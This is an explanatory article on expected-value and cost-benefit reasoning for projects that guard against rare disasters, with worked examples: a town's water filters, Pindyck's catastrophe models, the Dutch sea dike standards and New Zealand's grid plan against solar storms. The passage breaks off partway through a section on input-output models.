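# Expected-value reasoning for projects that insure against unlikely catastrophes

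## The calculation and what each part means

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing between actions whose results depend on chance. It multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. The sum, called the expected value, is what the action would yield on average if someone could repeat it many times. Insurers price policies this way, governments apply the method to flood defenses and safety rules, and some charitable funders use it to choose between causes.

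Expected-value reasoning is hard to apply to projects that cost money now and pay off only if a rare disaster happens. Examples include a grid operator's switching plan for solar storms, astronomers' surveys for asteroids, government-funded vaccine factories that stand idle between pandemics, and research on foods that grow without sunlight, in case smoke or ash darkens the sky. Such a project yields nothing visible in nearly every year, so a run of quiet years is poor evidence that the money was wasted. People have to judge the project beforehand, by calculation. They have long records to calculate from for floods, but none for some other disasters, which have never happened.

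### A small invented project

Suppose a town gets all its drinking water from one treatment plant near a geological fault. Geologists estimate a 0.5 percent chance each year of an earthquake strong enough to wreck the plant. The council could spend $1 million on mobile filtration units that would last 20 years. Whether to buy them depends on four quantities.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | The town's figure |
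|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p | Chance that the disaster happens at least once in the stated period | 9.5% over 20 years |
| Severity | S | Harm the disaster would do if nobody responded | $40 million |
| Share averted | m | Fraction of that harm the project would prevent, beyond what people would have done without it | 50% |
| Cost | C | Everything the project uses up over the same period | $1 million |

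Probability times severity gives the expected loss, here about $3.8 million. The filters would avert half of it, so their expected benefit is about $1.9 million. Subtracting the cost gives the net benefit:

net benefit = p × m × S − C = 0.095 × 0.5 × $40 million − $1 million ≈ $0.9 million

Dividing instead of subtracting gives the benefit-cost ratio, about 1.9. Anything above 1 passes.

Often the least certain of the four numbers is p, and there is a way to postpone the argument about it. Set the net benefit to zero and solve for the probability:

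break-even probability = C / (m × S) = $1 million / $20 million = 5 percent

The council only needs to know whether the chance of an earthquake over 20 years is above or below 5 percent, which works out at about 0.26 percent a year, or one such earthquake every 390 years. If every geologist's estimate is well above that threshold, their disagreements do not affect the decision.

The same figures give a conditional benefit-cost ratio of 20, which assumes the earthquake is certain to come. The break-even probability is 1 divided by that ratio, or 5 percent. If the true 20-year chance were 2 percent, the town would get back only 40 cents on the dollar. The break-even probability is accurate only if m and S are. Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. If the filters prevented 5 percent of the harm instead of 50, for example, the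 break-even probability would rise from 5 percent to 50.

### Where the inputs go wrong

The geologists gave an annual probability, and the table uses the probability over 20 years. The chance that the town goes a single year without the earthquake is 0.995. If the years are independent, the chance that it goes 20 years without one is 0.995^20, or about 0.905, which leaves a chance of about 0.095 of at least one earthquake. In general, the chance of at least one over n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p here is the chance in a single year.

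An analyst who uses the annual 0.5 percent chance with the full 20-year cost gets an expected benefit of $100,000 and rejects a good project. Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years is a milder error. It gives 10 percent here, which is close enough, but for a disaster with a 5 percent annual chance it gives 100 percent over 20 years instead of the correct 64 percent. A "once in 200 years" event has a 39 percent chance of happening over a century, though people tend to take the phrase to mean "not in my lifetime."

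Another limitation of the 1.9 ratio is that it is an average over the whole million dollars. Suppose the first $500,000 buys filters for the hospital and the crowded center and would avert $16 million of harm, while the second $500,000 serves scattered houses at the edge of town and would avert $4 million. In expectation, the first half returns about $1.5 million, three times its cost, and the second half returns about $380,000, less than its cost. The council should therefore buy only the first half, even though the package as a whole passes. A decision about the next dollar should depend on its marginal benefit, which is the good that this dollar does.

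GiveWell (2021), an American charity evaluator, explains the same point with malaria nets. In its example, the first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, which is not the cost of saving a life in either set of areas.

Outsiders most easily overstate m. On their own, the filters would prevent $30 million of the $40 million in harm. But without filters, the army and neighboring towns would send water tankers, which would prevent $10 million. The filters therefore add $20 million, or the 50 percent shown in the table. Someone who forgot the tankers would put m at 75 percent and the ratio at 2.9. If the tankers could prevent $25 million, the filters would add only $5 million, worth about $480,000 in expectation, which is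 less than the project's cost. People in a disaster also ration, repair, move away and change what they eat. A forecast that holds their behavior fixed credits the project with preventing harm that they would have prevented themselves.

The same problem applies to funding, because someone else might have paid. GiveWell gives the example of a donor who sends $50 to a vitamin A program that GiveWell was going to fund anyway. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, malaria nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets. Similarly, a donor who funds a disaster project that a government would have funded a year later has in effect paid for one extra year of the project.

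### Two ways to price the alternative

A dollar of cost matters because of what it would otherwise have achieved, which is its opportunity cost. Government economists usually measure costs and benefits in money and ask whether the benefits exceed the dollars spent. Charitable funders usually ask how many lives or years of health the same dollars would buy from the best rival program. The choice of method alone can determine whether a project is judged worth funding.

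Doing the calculation in money requires a price for deaths averted. The standard one is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses that value for analyses with a base year of 2025. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million; the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise. The value measures how a population trades money against small risks, not what a known person's life is worth.

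The calculation also needs a discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future sums. A dollar today can earn a return, so it is worth more than a dollar in 20 years. The town pays for its filters at once, while the earthquake may come in any of the 20 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the expected benefit drops from $1.9 million to $1.43 million. At 7 percent it drops to $1.02 million, which leaves almost no case for the filters. US budget guidance from 2003 paired these two rates for regulatory analysis. Over longer periods, the rate can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. A dollar of harm 50 years away counts for 23 cents at 3 percent and about 3 cents at 7 percent.

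A donor would compare the filters with other ways to save lives. Suppose the $40 million consists of two deaths, at $14.2 million each, and $11.6 million of damage, and that the filters would halve both. They have a 9.5 percent chance of ever being used, so spending $1 million on them averts an expected 0.095 deaths, at about $10.5 million per life. Subtracting the expected savings in damage from the cost lowers this to about $4.7 million per life. That is well under the official $14.2 million, so the filters pass the town's cost-benefit test. But GiveWell estimates that its top charities saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) on average over 2022 to 2024. Even at $5,500 per life, $1 million saves about 180 people.

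Both calculations are correct. The first tests whether the townspeople would be better off with the filters than with their money, and the second tests where a dollar that could go anywhere would do the most good. The first test suits the council because taxes that the town collects for its own safety would not otherwise be spent on malaria nets in Nigeria. A foundation with no tie to the town could buy the nets instead, so it should use the second test.

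Not all programs save lives, so funders also count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost. The measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill or disabled, with the latter weighted by severity. According to Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?*, some of the charity's programs restore a healthy year for less than $100.

Large funders turn such figures into a bar that every grant has to clear. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expressed its bar as a multiple. When it valued a DALY at $50,000, a grant that averted one for $50 had a return of 1,000x. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) puts the current bar at roughly 2,000x, which would be $25 per DALY at the old valuation or $50 at a valuation of $100,000. The bar was about 2,100x in 2023 and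 fell because the foundation's assets had grown, so the price of the alternative depends partly on how much money is available to give.

GiveWell compares grants with the good done by giving cash to very poor people (GiveWell, 2023). In 2025 it generally considered grants that it rated at 8 times that benchmark or better, and its grants averaged about 16 times. A disaster project that competes for the last dollar in the budget has to beat the marginal figure of about 8 times the benchmark, rather than the average of 16.

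These bars are less precise than they look. Comparing health with income requires an exchange rate, and GiveWell notes that there is little research on how people in poor countries trade one against the other. When Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. A funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will also tend to pick overestimates, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. A disaster project that clears or misses the bar by a factor of two therefore can't be reliably distinguished from it, whereas a factor of 850, as with the filters, is a meaningful difference.

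### Why protection can be worth more than the expected loss

Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. This is reasonable for most of them, because a dollar is worth more to someone whose house has burned down than to someone whose house is standing. The risk premium is the amount beyond the expected loss that a person or a society would pay to insure against it.

Economists usually model this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

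u(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η), or the logarithm of C when η = 1

C is consumption, everything people use up in a year, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption halves, an extra dollar becomes worth 2^η times as much to them, which is twice as much at η = 1 and eight times as much at η = 3.

Suppose a society faces a 1 percent chance of losing half its consumption. Its expected loss is 0.5 percent. The most it would pay to be rid of the risk is the fraction w that leaves it equally well off either way:

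u(1 − w) = 0.99 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0.5)

With logarithmic utility this becomes ln(1 − w) = 0.01 × ln(0.5), so w is 0.69 percent. With η = 3 it becomes (1 − w)^(−2) = 0.99 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03, and w is 1.47 percent, nearly three times the expected loss. How much the premium matters depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in consumption (1% chance) | Expected loss | Most society would pay, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
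|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.105% | 0.111% | 0.117% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.69% | 0.99% | 1.47% |
| 90% | 0.90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 29% |

The plain expected loss is a good enough guide for a 10 percent fall but nearly useless for a 90 percent fall, where the answer depends almost entirely on η, about which economists disagree. Fat tails also matter most in the bottom row. The Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters* explains that in a fat-tailed distribution the next disaster can be orders of magnitude worse than the previous record.

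Whether a premium is worth paying depends on how large the loss is for each person who bears it. If the water-plant disaster ruins a few hundred families, they have good reason to pay a premium. If a national government fully compensates the families and spreads the $40 million cost over all its taxpayers, each loses less than a dollar and the premium vanishes.

### Pindyck's guarantee

*Projects to Avoid Catastrophes* (Pindyck, 2013) extends the problem to two dates, today and T years ahead. Consumption grows at a normal rate g unless a catastrophe strikes in between, in which case consumption at the later date is lower by a fraction φ. The government offers to guarantee that this fall will not happen if society gives up a fraction θ of its consumption at both dates. The model leaves out how the government would prevent the fall.

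Pindyck prices the guarantee as a trader would price an option. He builds a portfolio, a claim on consumption combined with borrowing at the safe interest rate r, that pays exactly what the guarantee pays in each outcome. The two must then cost the same, which gives

θ = 1 − ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^T

With growth of 2 percent, a safe rate of 1 percent and a horizon of 50 years, the guarantee is worth 39 percent of consumption. Over 10 years it is worth 10 percent. If growth is 1.5 percent, the 50-year figure drops to 22 percent.

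The formula includes neither the probability of the catastrophe nor its size, because the guarantee turns a risky claim on the future into a safe promise of 2 percent growth, which is very valuable when safe bonds pay 1 percent. In a complete model the danger would affect those market rates, but Pindyck takes them as given. So θ is a price for certainty about growth in general. It can't be used to decide whether asteroids or floods are the greater concern, because making either one half as likely leaves θ unchanged.

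Willingness to pay does depend on the danger, and it can be far lower than the option price. Suppose there is a 1 percent annual chance of a 30 percent fall in consumption, with a 50-year horizon, growth of 2 percent and η = 2. In the model, society would give up at most about 4 percent of consumption, while the option price is 39 percent. One reason society would give up so little is that the people who would suffer the fall would already be 2.7 times as rich as people today. Pindyck tabulates ten combinations of assumptions, and society should accept the guarantee at its option price in only two of them, both of which assume a 2 percent annual chance of losing 60 percent of consumption.

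A third number is the cost of building the protection. If society would pay 4 percent and engineers can build it for 1 percent, the project is worth doing, whatever a trader would charge for the equivalent contract. Option price, willingness to pay and building cost are easy to confuse, and a high option price is little evidence about the other two.

The model also affects the choice of discount rate. Pindyck compares protection to a put option, a contract that pays its holder when the price of something falls below an agreed level. Buyers of such contracts accept an expected loss because the money arrives when they need it most. With a 30 percent chance of a 30 percent fall over 50 years, the guarantee's price equals the present value of its expected payout at a discount rate of about minus 2 percent a year. A rate based on ordinary investments, which do well when the economy does well,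 therefore undervalues a project that pays out when the economy collapses. It is less clear how far below zero the right rate is, and in Pindyck's examples it becomes positive once the catastrophe is likely and severe enough.

When catastrophes are big enough to change how rich a whole society is, decisions about which ones to avert depend on one another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to happen and each cutting future consumption in half. With η = 2, society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert one disaster if the other remained, but only 60 percent to avert both, rather than the 80 percent that adding the two amounts would suggest. If each disaster costs 35 percent to avert, both projects pass when judged separately. Yet society does best by averting exactly one, because paying for the first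 leaves it too poor for the second to be worth the price. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary rule of doing every project that passes holds when projects are small relative to the economy and not too numerous, as with a dam or the town's filters.

### Fewer disasters or milder ones

Instead of buying filters, the council could reinforce the plant so that an earthquake is half as likely to wreck it. Halving the probability and halving the harm both avert half the expected loss, so m is 0.5 either way.

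A cautious buyer should not treat measures that shrink a loss and measures that make it less likely alike. In 1972, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called the first kind self-insurance and the second self-protection. Self-insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one. Self-protection "does not redistribute income," as they put it (quoted in Peter, 2024, *The economics of self-protection*), because the buyer is poorer by its cost whether or not the disaster comes.

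In Peter's example, someone with 200 faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to lower that chance to 35 percent. The expected loss falls by 30, from 65 to 35, which equals the price, so a buyer who cares only about averages is indifferent. But the worst outcome falls from having 100 left to having 70, because an unlucky buyer loses both the payment and the 100. Someone with logarithmic utility should refuse. The same person should accept a measure that shrinks the possible loss from 100 to 70 at its fair price of 19.5, which raises the worst outcome from 100 to 110.5.

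In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, a 1984 working paper published as a journal note in 1985, Dionne and Eeckhoudt proved that more risk aversion always raises the demand for self-insurance but need not raise the demand for self-protection. *Risk and Choice* (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) reports that in Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example with a quadratic utility function, risk aversion increases self-protection only when the probability of loss is below one half.

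That is mostly reassuring for rare disasters. A buyer with logarithmic utility who has 200 and faces a 2 percent chance of losing 100 would pay the fair price of 1 to cut that chance to 1 percent. But the threshold is not always one half. It depends on the buyer's preferences, and Peter warns that it is hard to determine in practice. It can also drop very low when the loss is close to total. If the same buyer could lose 198 of the 200, the fair price for the same reduction would be 1.98, nearly everything left after the disaster, and the buyer should refuse. Many real measures reduce both the chance of a loss and its size. Peter and Zhang (2026) find in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection* that the effect of risk aversion on these measures also depends on a probability threshold.

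The argument for a premium rests on dollars being worth more to people who have fewer of them. But for a donor who counts every life equally, the thousandth death in a disaster is as bad as the first, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad as 10 certain deaths. This donor adds no risk premium and compares the project's expected lives saved per dollar with the same figure for malaria nets. Disasters can also impoverish the survivors, so Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, model deaths and lost consumption separately. A donor who cares how the survivors live could reasonably add a premium for the lost consumption but not for the deaths.

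## Dutch sea dikes: deciding how much protection to buy

The town with the water filters had to accept or reject a fixed package. Dike builders have to decide how much protection to buy, because a dike can be any height, and each extra centimeter costs money and makes a flood slightly less likely. Dutch engineers and economists have worked on that question since 1953, using unusually long records of the sea.

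On February 1, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands. The flood killed 1,835 people and drove more than 72,000 from their homes, according to the final report of the Delta Committee (1962), which the government had appointed 17 days after the flood to prevent another. At the Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 meters above the Dutch reference level, which is roughly the mean sea level at Amsterdam. The previous record at the Hook was 3.28 meters, from 1894.

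Dutch engineers once built each dike to hold back the highest flood ever observed at that spot, which left no defense against a higher one. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder showed that much higher floods were likely. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) recounts that by 1946 the state waterworks agency knew that almost 60 kilometers of dike in the province of Zeeland fell short of requirements, but kept this secret.

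The Delta Committee enlisted the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. In October 1953 the head of Delft's hydraulic laboratory asked David van Dantzig and his colleagues at the Centre how high the dikes should be. They gave a provisional answer in December, and van Dantzig published his full answer, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, in *Econometrica* in 1956.

### Van Dantzig's model

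Wemelsfelder found that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given height shrinks by a constant factor with every extra meter, but never reaches zero. No dike is therefore completely safe, and its builders have to decide how high to make it.

Suppose the government raises the dike around a polder, an area of low-lying land, by x meters at a cost of k per meter. The yearly chance of a flood falls from P₀ to P₀·e^(−αx), where α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. If water tops the dike, it destroys everything in the polder, worth V; otherwise there is no damage.

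The expected loss each year is then P₀·V·e^(−αx). A constant yearly sum that continues forever is worth that sum divided by the discount rate δ today, so the total cost of building and flooding together is

total cost = kx + P₀·V·e^(−αx) / δ

The first term rises steadily with height. The second falls steeply and then levels off. The total is lowest where one more meter of dike costs exactly as much as it saves in future losses:

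k = α·P₀·V·e^(−αx) / δ

Solving for x gives the best height to add:

x* = (1/α) × ln(α·P₀·V / (δ·k))

Van Dantzig supplied deliberately pessimistic figures. The existing dike holds back water up to 4.25 meters and has a 0.38 percent chance of failing each year. The polder is worth 10 billion guilders, each meter of added height costs 42 million, and α is 2.6 per meter. The discount rate, which is the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth, is 2 percent. With these numbers, the expression inside the logarithm is about 118, its logarithm is 4.77, and x* is 1.83 meters.

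| Dike raised by | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost (million guilders) | Discounted future losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 263 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 m | 1 in 3,500 | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 1.5 m | 1 in 13,000 | 63 | 38 | 101 |
| 1.83 m | 1 in 31,000 | 77 | 16 | 93 |
| 2.5 m | 1 in 175,000 | 105 | 3 | 108 |
| 3 m | 1 in 640,000 | 126 | 1 | 127 |

The first centimeter of added dike height returns almost 118 guilders for each guilder spent, and the return falls to one guilder by 1.83 meters. Raising the dike by three meters would still have a benefit-cost ratio of about 15, but the last 1.17 meters would cost 49 million guilders and avert losses of only 15 million.

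The simple formula puts the top of the dike at about 6.1 meters. Van Dantzig's fuller version accounts for the slow sinking of the dikes relative to the sea and doubles V to allow for deaths and other harms that have no market price. With the pessimistic figures, it gives 6.73 meters. Van Dantzig considered that combination too gloomy and thought roughly 6 meters was safe enough.

### Why the answer is sturdy

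An error in the damage estimate matters much less here than it did for the town's filters, because the best dike height depends on the logarithm of the damage, V. Doubling V raises the best height by ln(2)/α, or 27 centimeters. That is about 0.3 times the height needed to cut the chance of a flood tenfold, which is ln(10)/α, or 89 centimeters. Doubling P₀ or halving the cost per meter has the same effect as doubling V, as does halving the discount rate if V stays constant.

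Large errors still cost money, and underestimating V costs more than overestimating it. A planner who overestimates V tenfold builds 2.72 meters, at a total cost 24 percent above the minimum. One who underestimates it tenfold builds 0.95 meters, at a total cost more than twice the minimum. A planner in doubt should therefore build too high rather than too low.

Substituting x* back into the flood probability shows what level of safety is best:

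best yearly chance of a flood = δ·k / (α·V)

The height of the existing dike no longer affects the result, but a more valuable polder should still have a lower chance of flooding. The Delta Committee broadly followed this principle when it varied its standards. It chose a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for central Holland, where about 4 million people lived, and one with a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,000 for the less populous southwest. The two levels differed by only about 30 centimeters.

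Van Dantzig's calculation for central Holland, as Voorendt describes it, pointed to a design level of 6 meters at the Hook of Holland, with a 1 in 125,000 chance of being exceeded each year. The committee's level of 5 meters was only one meter lower but 12.5 times as likely to be exceeded. It thought he had exaggerated the damage, because water slightly above the design level would not necessarily destroy everything, and it rejected his doubling of V. Van Dantzig replied that the committee would come to regret so low a standard.

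### From a century of records to 10,000 years

Errors in α affect the best height more, because α also appears outside the logarithm. Halving α in the worked example raises the best height from 1.83 to 3.13 meters. Statisticians estimate α from how quickly the frequency of past floods falls with height, and then have to assume that the same trend continues far beyond anything on record. Solar storms pose the same problem.

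Wemelsfelder used the high tides of 1888 to 1937, and the committee used the century from 1859 to 1958. Floods below about 3 meters were frequent enough to support a reliable line. Higher floods were so rare that several lines fit the data. The committee adopted one that gives a level of 5 meters a yearly chance of about 1 in 10,000. The Mathematical Centre described this estimate as "not entirely unacceptable" but on the low side.

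Van Dantzig noticed that the highest floods tended to be higher than the straight line predicted, perhaps because a different type of storm had caused them. When his colleagues analyzed only storms whose paths stayed within a narrow band of latitudes, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 to 25 centimeters. With the other figures in the example unchanged, this adds 23 centimeters to the best height, nearly as much as doubling the damage would.

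The committee also asked how much worse the 1953 storm could have been. A higher tide would have added 44 centimeters to the water level, a worse storm track 30, the storm's peak coinciding with high tide 21, and resonance in the North Sea 20. These add up to 1.15 meters, which again gives a level of 5 meters at the Hook of Holland. This makes such a flood physically credible but does not establish its probability, and meteorologists considered even higher levels possible.

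Later records are consistent with the committee's estimate. In 2014 Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft University of Technology analyzed 150 years of storms and put the 1-in-10,000 level at 4.84 meters. But Verhagen, like the committee, extended a straight line beyond the recorded storms, and a record of 150 years has only a 1.5 percent chance of containing a 1-in-10,000 flood. If the rarest storms follow a different pattern, the record probably does not include one that would reveal it.

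### The calculation behind the 2017 standards

Van Dantzig's solution restores the same flood probability each time the government renews a dike. Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's policy analysis bureau, found that this is wrong when the economy is growing, because the best flood probability falls as V rises. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam argues that the expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range instead. Each round of construction has fixed costs, so it pays to raise a dike in large steps. Between steps, the expected loss rises as property accumulates and the land sinks, until another step is worth its cost.

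The question became urgent in 2008, when a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. In *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014), Eijgenraam, Kind, Bak and colleagues tested this recommendation for all 53 large areas enclosed by dikes or high ground. They counted each death as a loss of about €6 million, based on a survey of people living behind the dikes. The value used for road deaths was €2.5 million.

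Stricter standards were worth the money in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse valleys, southern Flevoland with the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. The old standards had been strictest on the coast, where the land is lowest. But floodwater along the rivers would be deeper and do more damage than planners had assumed. The upgrades in the three regions would cost €3.7 billion and earn at least 5.5 percent in their first year. Upgrades elsewhere would earn about 1 percent, so Eijgenraam and colleagues advised postponing them.

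The €7.8 billion difference they report is a saving relative to a recommendation that the government never adopted, not a cut in actual spending. They also estimate benefits of about €10 billion between 2017 and 2050, without discounting. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits fall to about €5.7 billion, which is still more than the cost, and the dikes would continue to avert losses after 2050.

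The team estimated how uncertain the standards were with a Monte Carlo model, which repeated the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. If the best estimate for an area was a flood chance of 1 in 2,000 a year, the middle 80 percent of results could run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the damage a flood would do in 2050. With van Dantzig's α, that fivefold range corresponds to about 60 centimeters of dike height. The ranking of areas, which helps a government decide where to build first, was more stable than the standards themselves.

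The law that took effect in 2017 also changed what the standards measure. The new standards limit the chance of flooding, while the old ones gave the chance that the water would exceed a design level and assumed that a dike would hold until then. But water can also wash sand out from under a dike and make it collapse. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, part of an online textbook, notes that river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had a yearly chance of failure nearer 1 in 100.

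### A limit on each person's risk

The logarithm in van Dantzig's formula makes his answer robust to errors in the inputs, but it also makes the answer insensitive to deaths. He found that any price for a life that he considered acceptable would raise the dike by a barely perceptible amount, and he thought it senseless to add one centimeter on account of human lives. He doubled V as a stopgap, but conceded that science could not determine the right factor and that the responsible authorities would have to choose it.

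Since 2017 Dutch policy has dealt with deaths more directly. Nobody living behind the dikes should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, after allowing for evacuation. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), a letter from the water minister to parliament, calls this limit the starting point. An area gets a stricter standard if a flood there could cause great economic damage, kill many people at once or disable vital infrastructure.

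A cost-benefit test alone can leave a few people facing more risk than the limit allows because there is little property around them. Suppose a polder has 200 residents, and a flood there would do €50 million of harm, including the monetary value assigned to deaths. Raising the dike costs €10 million per meter, the discount rate is 3 percent and α is 2.6. The flood probability that minimizes total expected cost is then 1 in 433 a year. If half the residents leave in time and 2 percent of the others drown, each resident has a 1-in-43,000 yearly chance of dying, more than twice the limit of 1 in 100,000. Meeting the limit requires lowering the flood probability to 1 in 1,000 a year by raising the dike another 32 centimeters. This costs €3.2 million and averts €2.2 million of expected harm, so the country pays a net €1 million to give the residents the same minimum safety as everyone else.

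That is a choice about fairness, which can't be settled by calculating expected value. Eijgenraam and colleagues describe the decision on standards as a massive trade-off between efficiency and equity. In 2012 the responsible state secretary accepted their three regions but also asked for a guaranteed minimum level of protection everywhere.

The limit still depends on uncertain estimates, especially of how many people would escape a flood. A recent official review found that the 2017 standards were based on too low an estimate for the Wadden Islands, off the northern coast. The minister now plans to relax one standard on the island of Terschelling from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100, and those on Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The Schiermonnikoog change removes most of the need for a planned dike reinforcement. Northern officials wanted separate rules for the islands, but the minister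 refused, arguing that unnecessary reinforcement would take money from places that urgently need it.

### What a rising sea changes

The sea along the Dutch coast has risen by tens of centimeters since 1890, and faster in recent decades, according to *Zeespiegelstijging langs de Nederlandse kust en mondiaal, 1890-2025* (2026), part of the Compendium voor de Leefomgeving, a set of official environmental indicators. With van Dantzig's α, another meter of sea-level rise would make floods about 13 times as likely behind a dike of unchanged height.

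The formula for the best flood probability does not include the sea level, however, and Eijgenraam and colleagues show that the speed of sea-level rise hardly affects their recommended standards. If the sea rises faster, the government has to raise the dikes more often to keep the same level of safety. In the January letter, the minister also expects the standards to remain suitable as the sea rises, though meeting them may cost more.

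A six-year Dutch research program that ended in 2026 examined fixed sea level rises of 0.5 to 5 meters, regardless of when they might occur. Recent revisions to emissions scenarios may therefore change when the country needs a given defense, but not what that defense must withstand. The program's closing letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), says that the present approach can technically cope with a rise of at least 3 meters. After a rise of 1 meter, 60 percent of the main defenses, more than 2,100 kilometers, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050.

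The national program is already behind schedule. In its first ten years it brought 230 of the 1,400 kilometers that need reinforcement up to standard, and finishing by 2050 would take about twice that pace. Costs are also rising faster than inflation. In September 2026 Co Verdaas, the official in charge of the wider Delta Programme, called for spending on flood defenses, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1 percent of GDP to at least 2 percent (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*).

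If the building cost per meter doubles and nothing else changes, the best standard allows twice the flood probability, and the best dike is 27 centimeters lower. The limit on each person's risk does not depend on cost.

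## New Zealand's power grid: a cheap plan against solar storms

Grid operators who worry about solar storms have less data than the Dutch engineers, who could fit their flood curve to a century of tides. The standard hourly index of magnetic storms starts in 1957, and the storm that operators fear most happened in 1859, before power grids existed. Economists have nevertheless estimated what such a storm would cost New Zealand and how much several kinds of protection would save. They calculated benefit-cost ratios as high as 330, all on the assumption that the storm happens.

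### How a solar storm reaches a transformer

The sun sometimes throws off a huge cloud of magnetized gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud hits the Earth, the Earth's magnetic field fluctuates, which creates an electric field in the ground. Places far apart are then at different voltages, and a long transmission line is an easy path for current between them. The current enters the line through a transformer's earth connection at one end and returns to the ground through another transformer at the other end.

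Engineers design these transformers for alternating current, which in New Zealand reverses direction 100 times a second. The storm's current changes so slowly that it acts like direct current. It magnetizes the transformer's iron core in one direction until, for part of each cycle, the core can't be magnetized any further. The transformer then heats up and disturbs the voltage in the surrounding grid. In March 1989 this effect brought down Quebec's grid and cut off 6 million customers for about nine hours. In November 2001 a storm damaged a transformer in Dunedin, New Zealand, beyond repair.

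Transpower, which owns and runs New Zealand's high-voltage grid, responded with an emergency procedure for the far south of the country, but this covered too small an area. In *Geomagnetically Induced Current Modeling in New Zealand*, Mac Manus and colleagues (2022) simulated nine versions of an extreme storm and found 13 to 35 percent of the country's transformers at risk of damage, spread over both main islands. In August 2022 the researchers, most of them from the University of Otago, met Transpower's operators in the company's simulation room and worked out a national plan with them.

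The plan consists mainly of switching off 24 transmission lines when a severe storm arrives. Where two lines run side by side, switching one off raises the resistance of the route, which reduces the storm current while the other line keeps delivering power. But the storm current can move to a neighboring transformer, or the remaining lines can overload, so researchers tested each proposed change on a model of the storm currents and on Transpower's model of the network. According to *Geomagnetically Induced Current Mitigation in New Zealand* (Mac Manus and colleagues, 2023), the plan lowers the total storm current in the network by 16 percent and reduces the current in 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk.

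Transpower could also use islanding or blocking devices. Islanding means separating part of the grid so that it runs on its own, without long lines to collect storm current. A blocking device is a capacitor between a transformer and the ground that stops direct current but lets alternating current through.

### What the storm would cost

In *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of seven scenarios they had drawn up with Transpower. In the worst one, the whole country loses power for three days and regains it over the next three, at a cost of NZ$1.75 to 3.58 billion. In a milder one, the South Island loses all power and the North Island loses a fifth of its electricity because the link that brings southern hydropower north is down.

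The main scenario without protection uses modeled currents instead of these blanket assumptions. Operators or automatic relays disconnect any substation that receives more than 500 amperes, or 250 for each of two transformers. The affected places have no power for three days, and restoring it takes up to three more. The last four scenarios repeat this with different protective measures.

To turn lost electricity into lost GDP, the team used input-output models, which track how much each industry buys from every other. The demand-side version starts from households that buy less during the outage:

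lost output = (I − A)⁻¹ × fall in household demand

A is the table of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In an economy with one industry that spends 40 cents on inputs for each dollar of output, a $1 fall in demand would reduce output by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or $1.67. The supply-side version calculates losses in the other direction, from firms that can't produce to the customers who need their goods. The team ran each version with two measures of the outage, one based on the number of people or workers affected and the other on a survey of what outages cost, which gave four methods in total.

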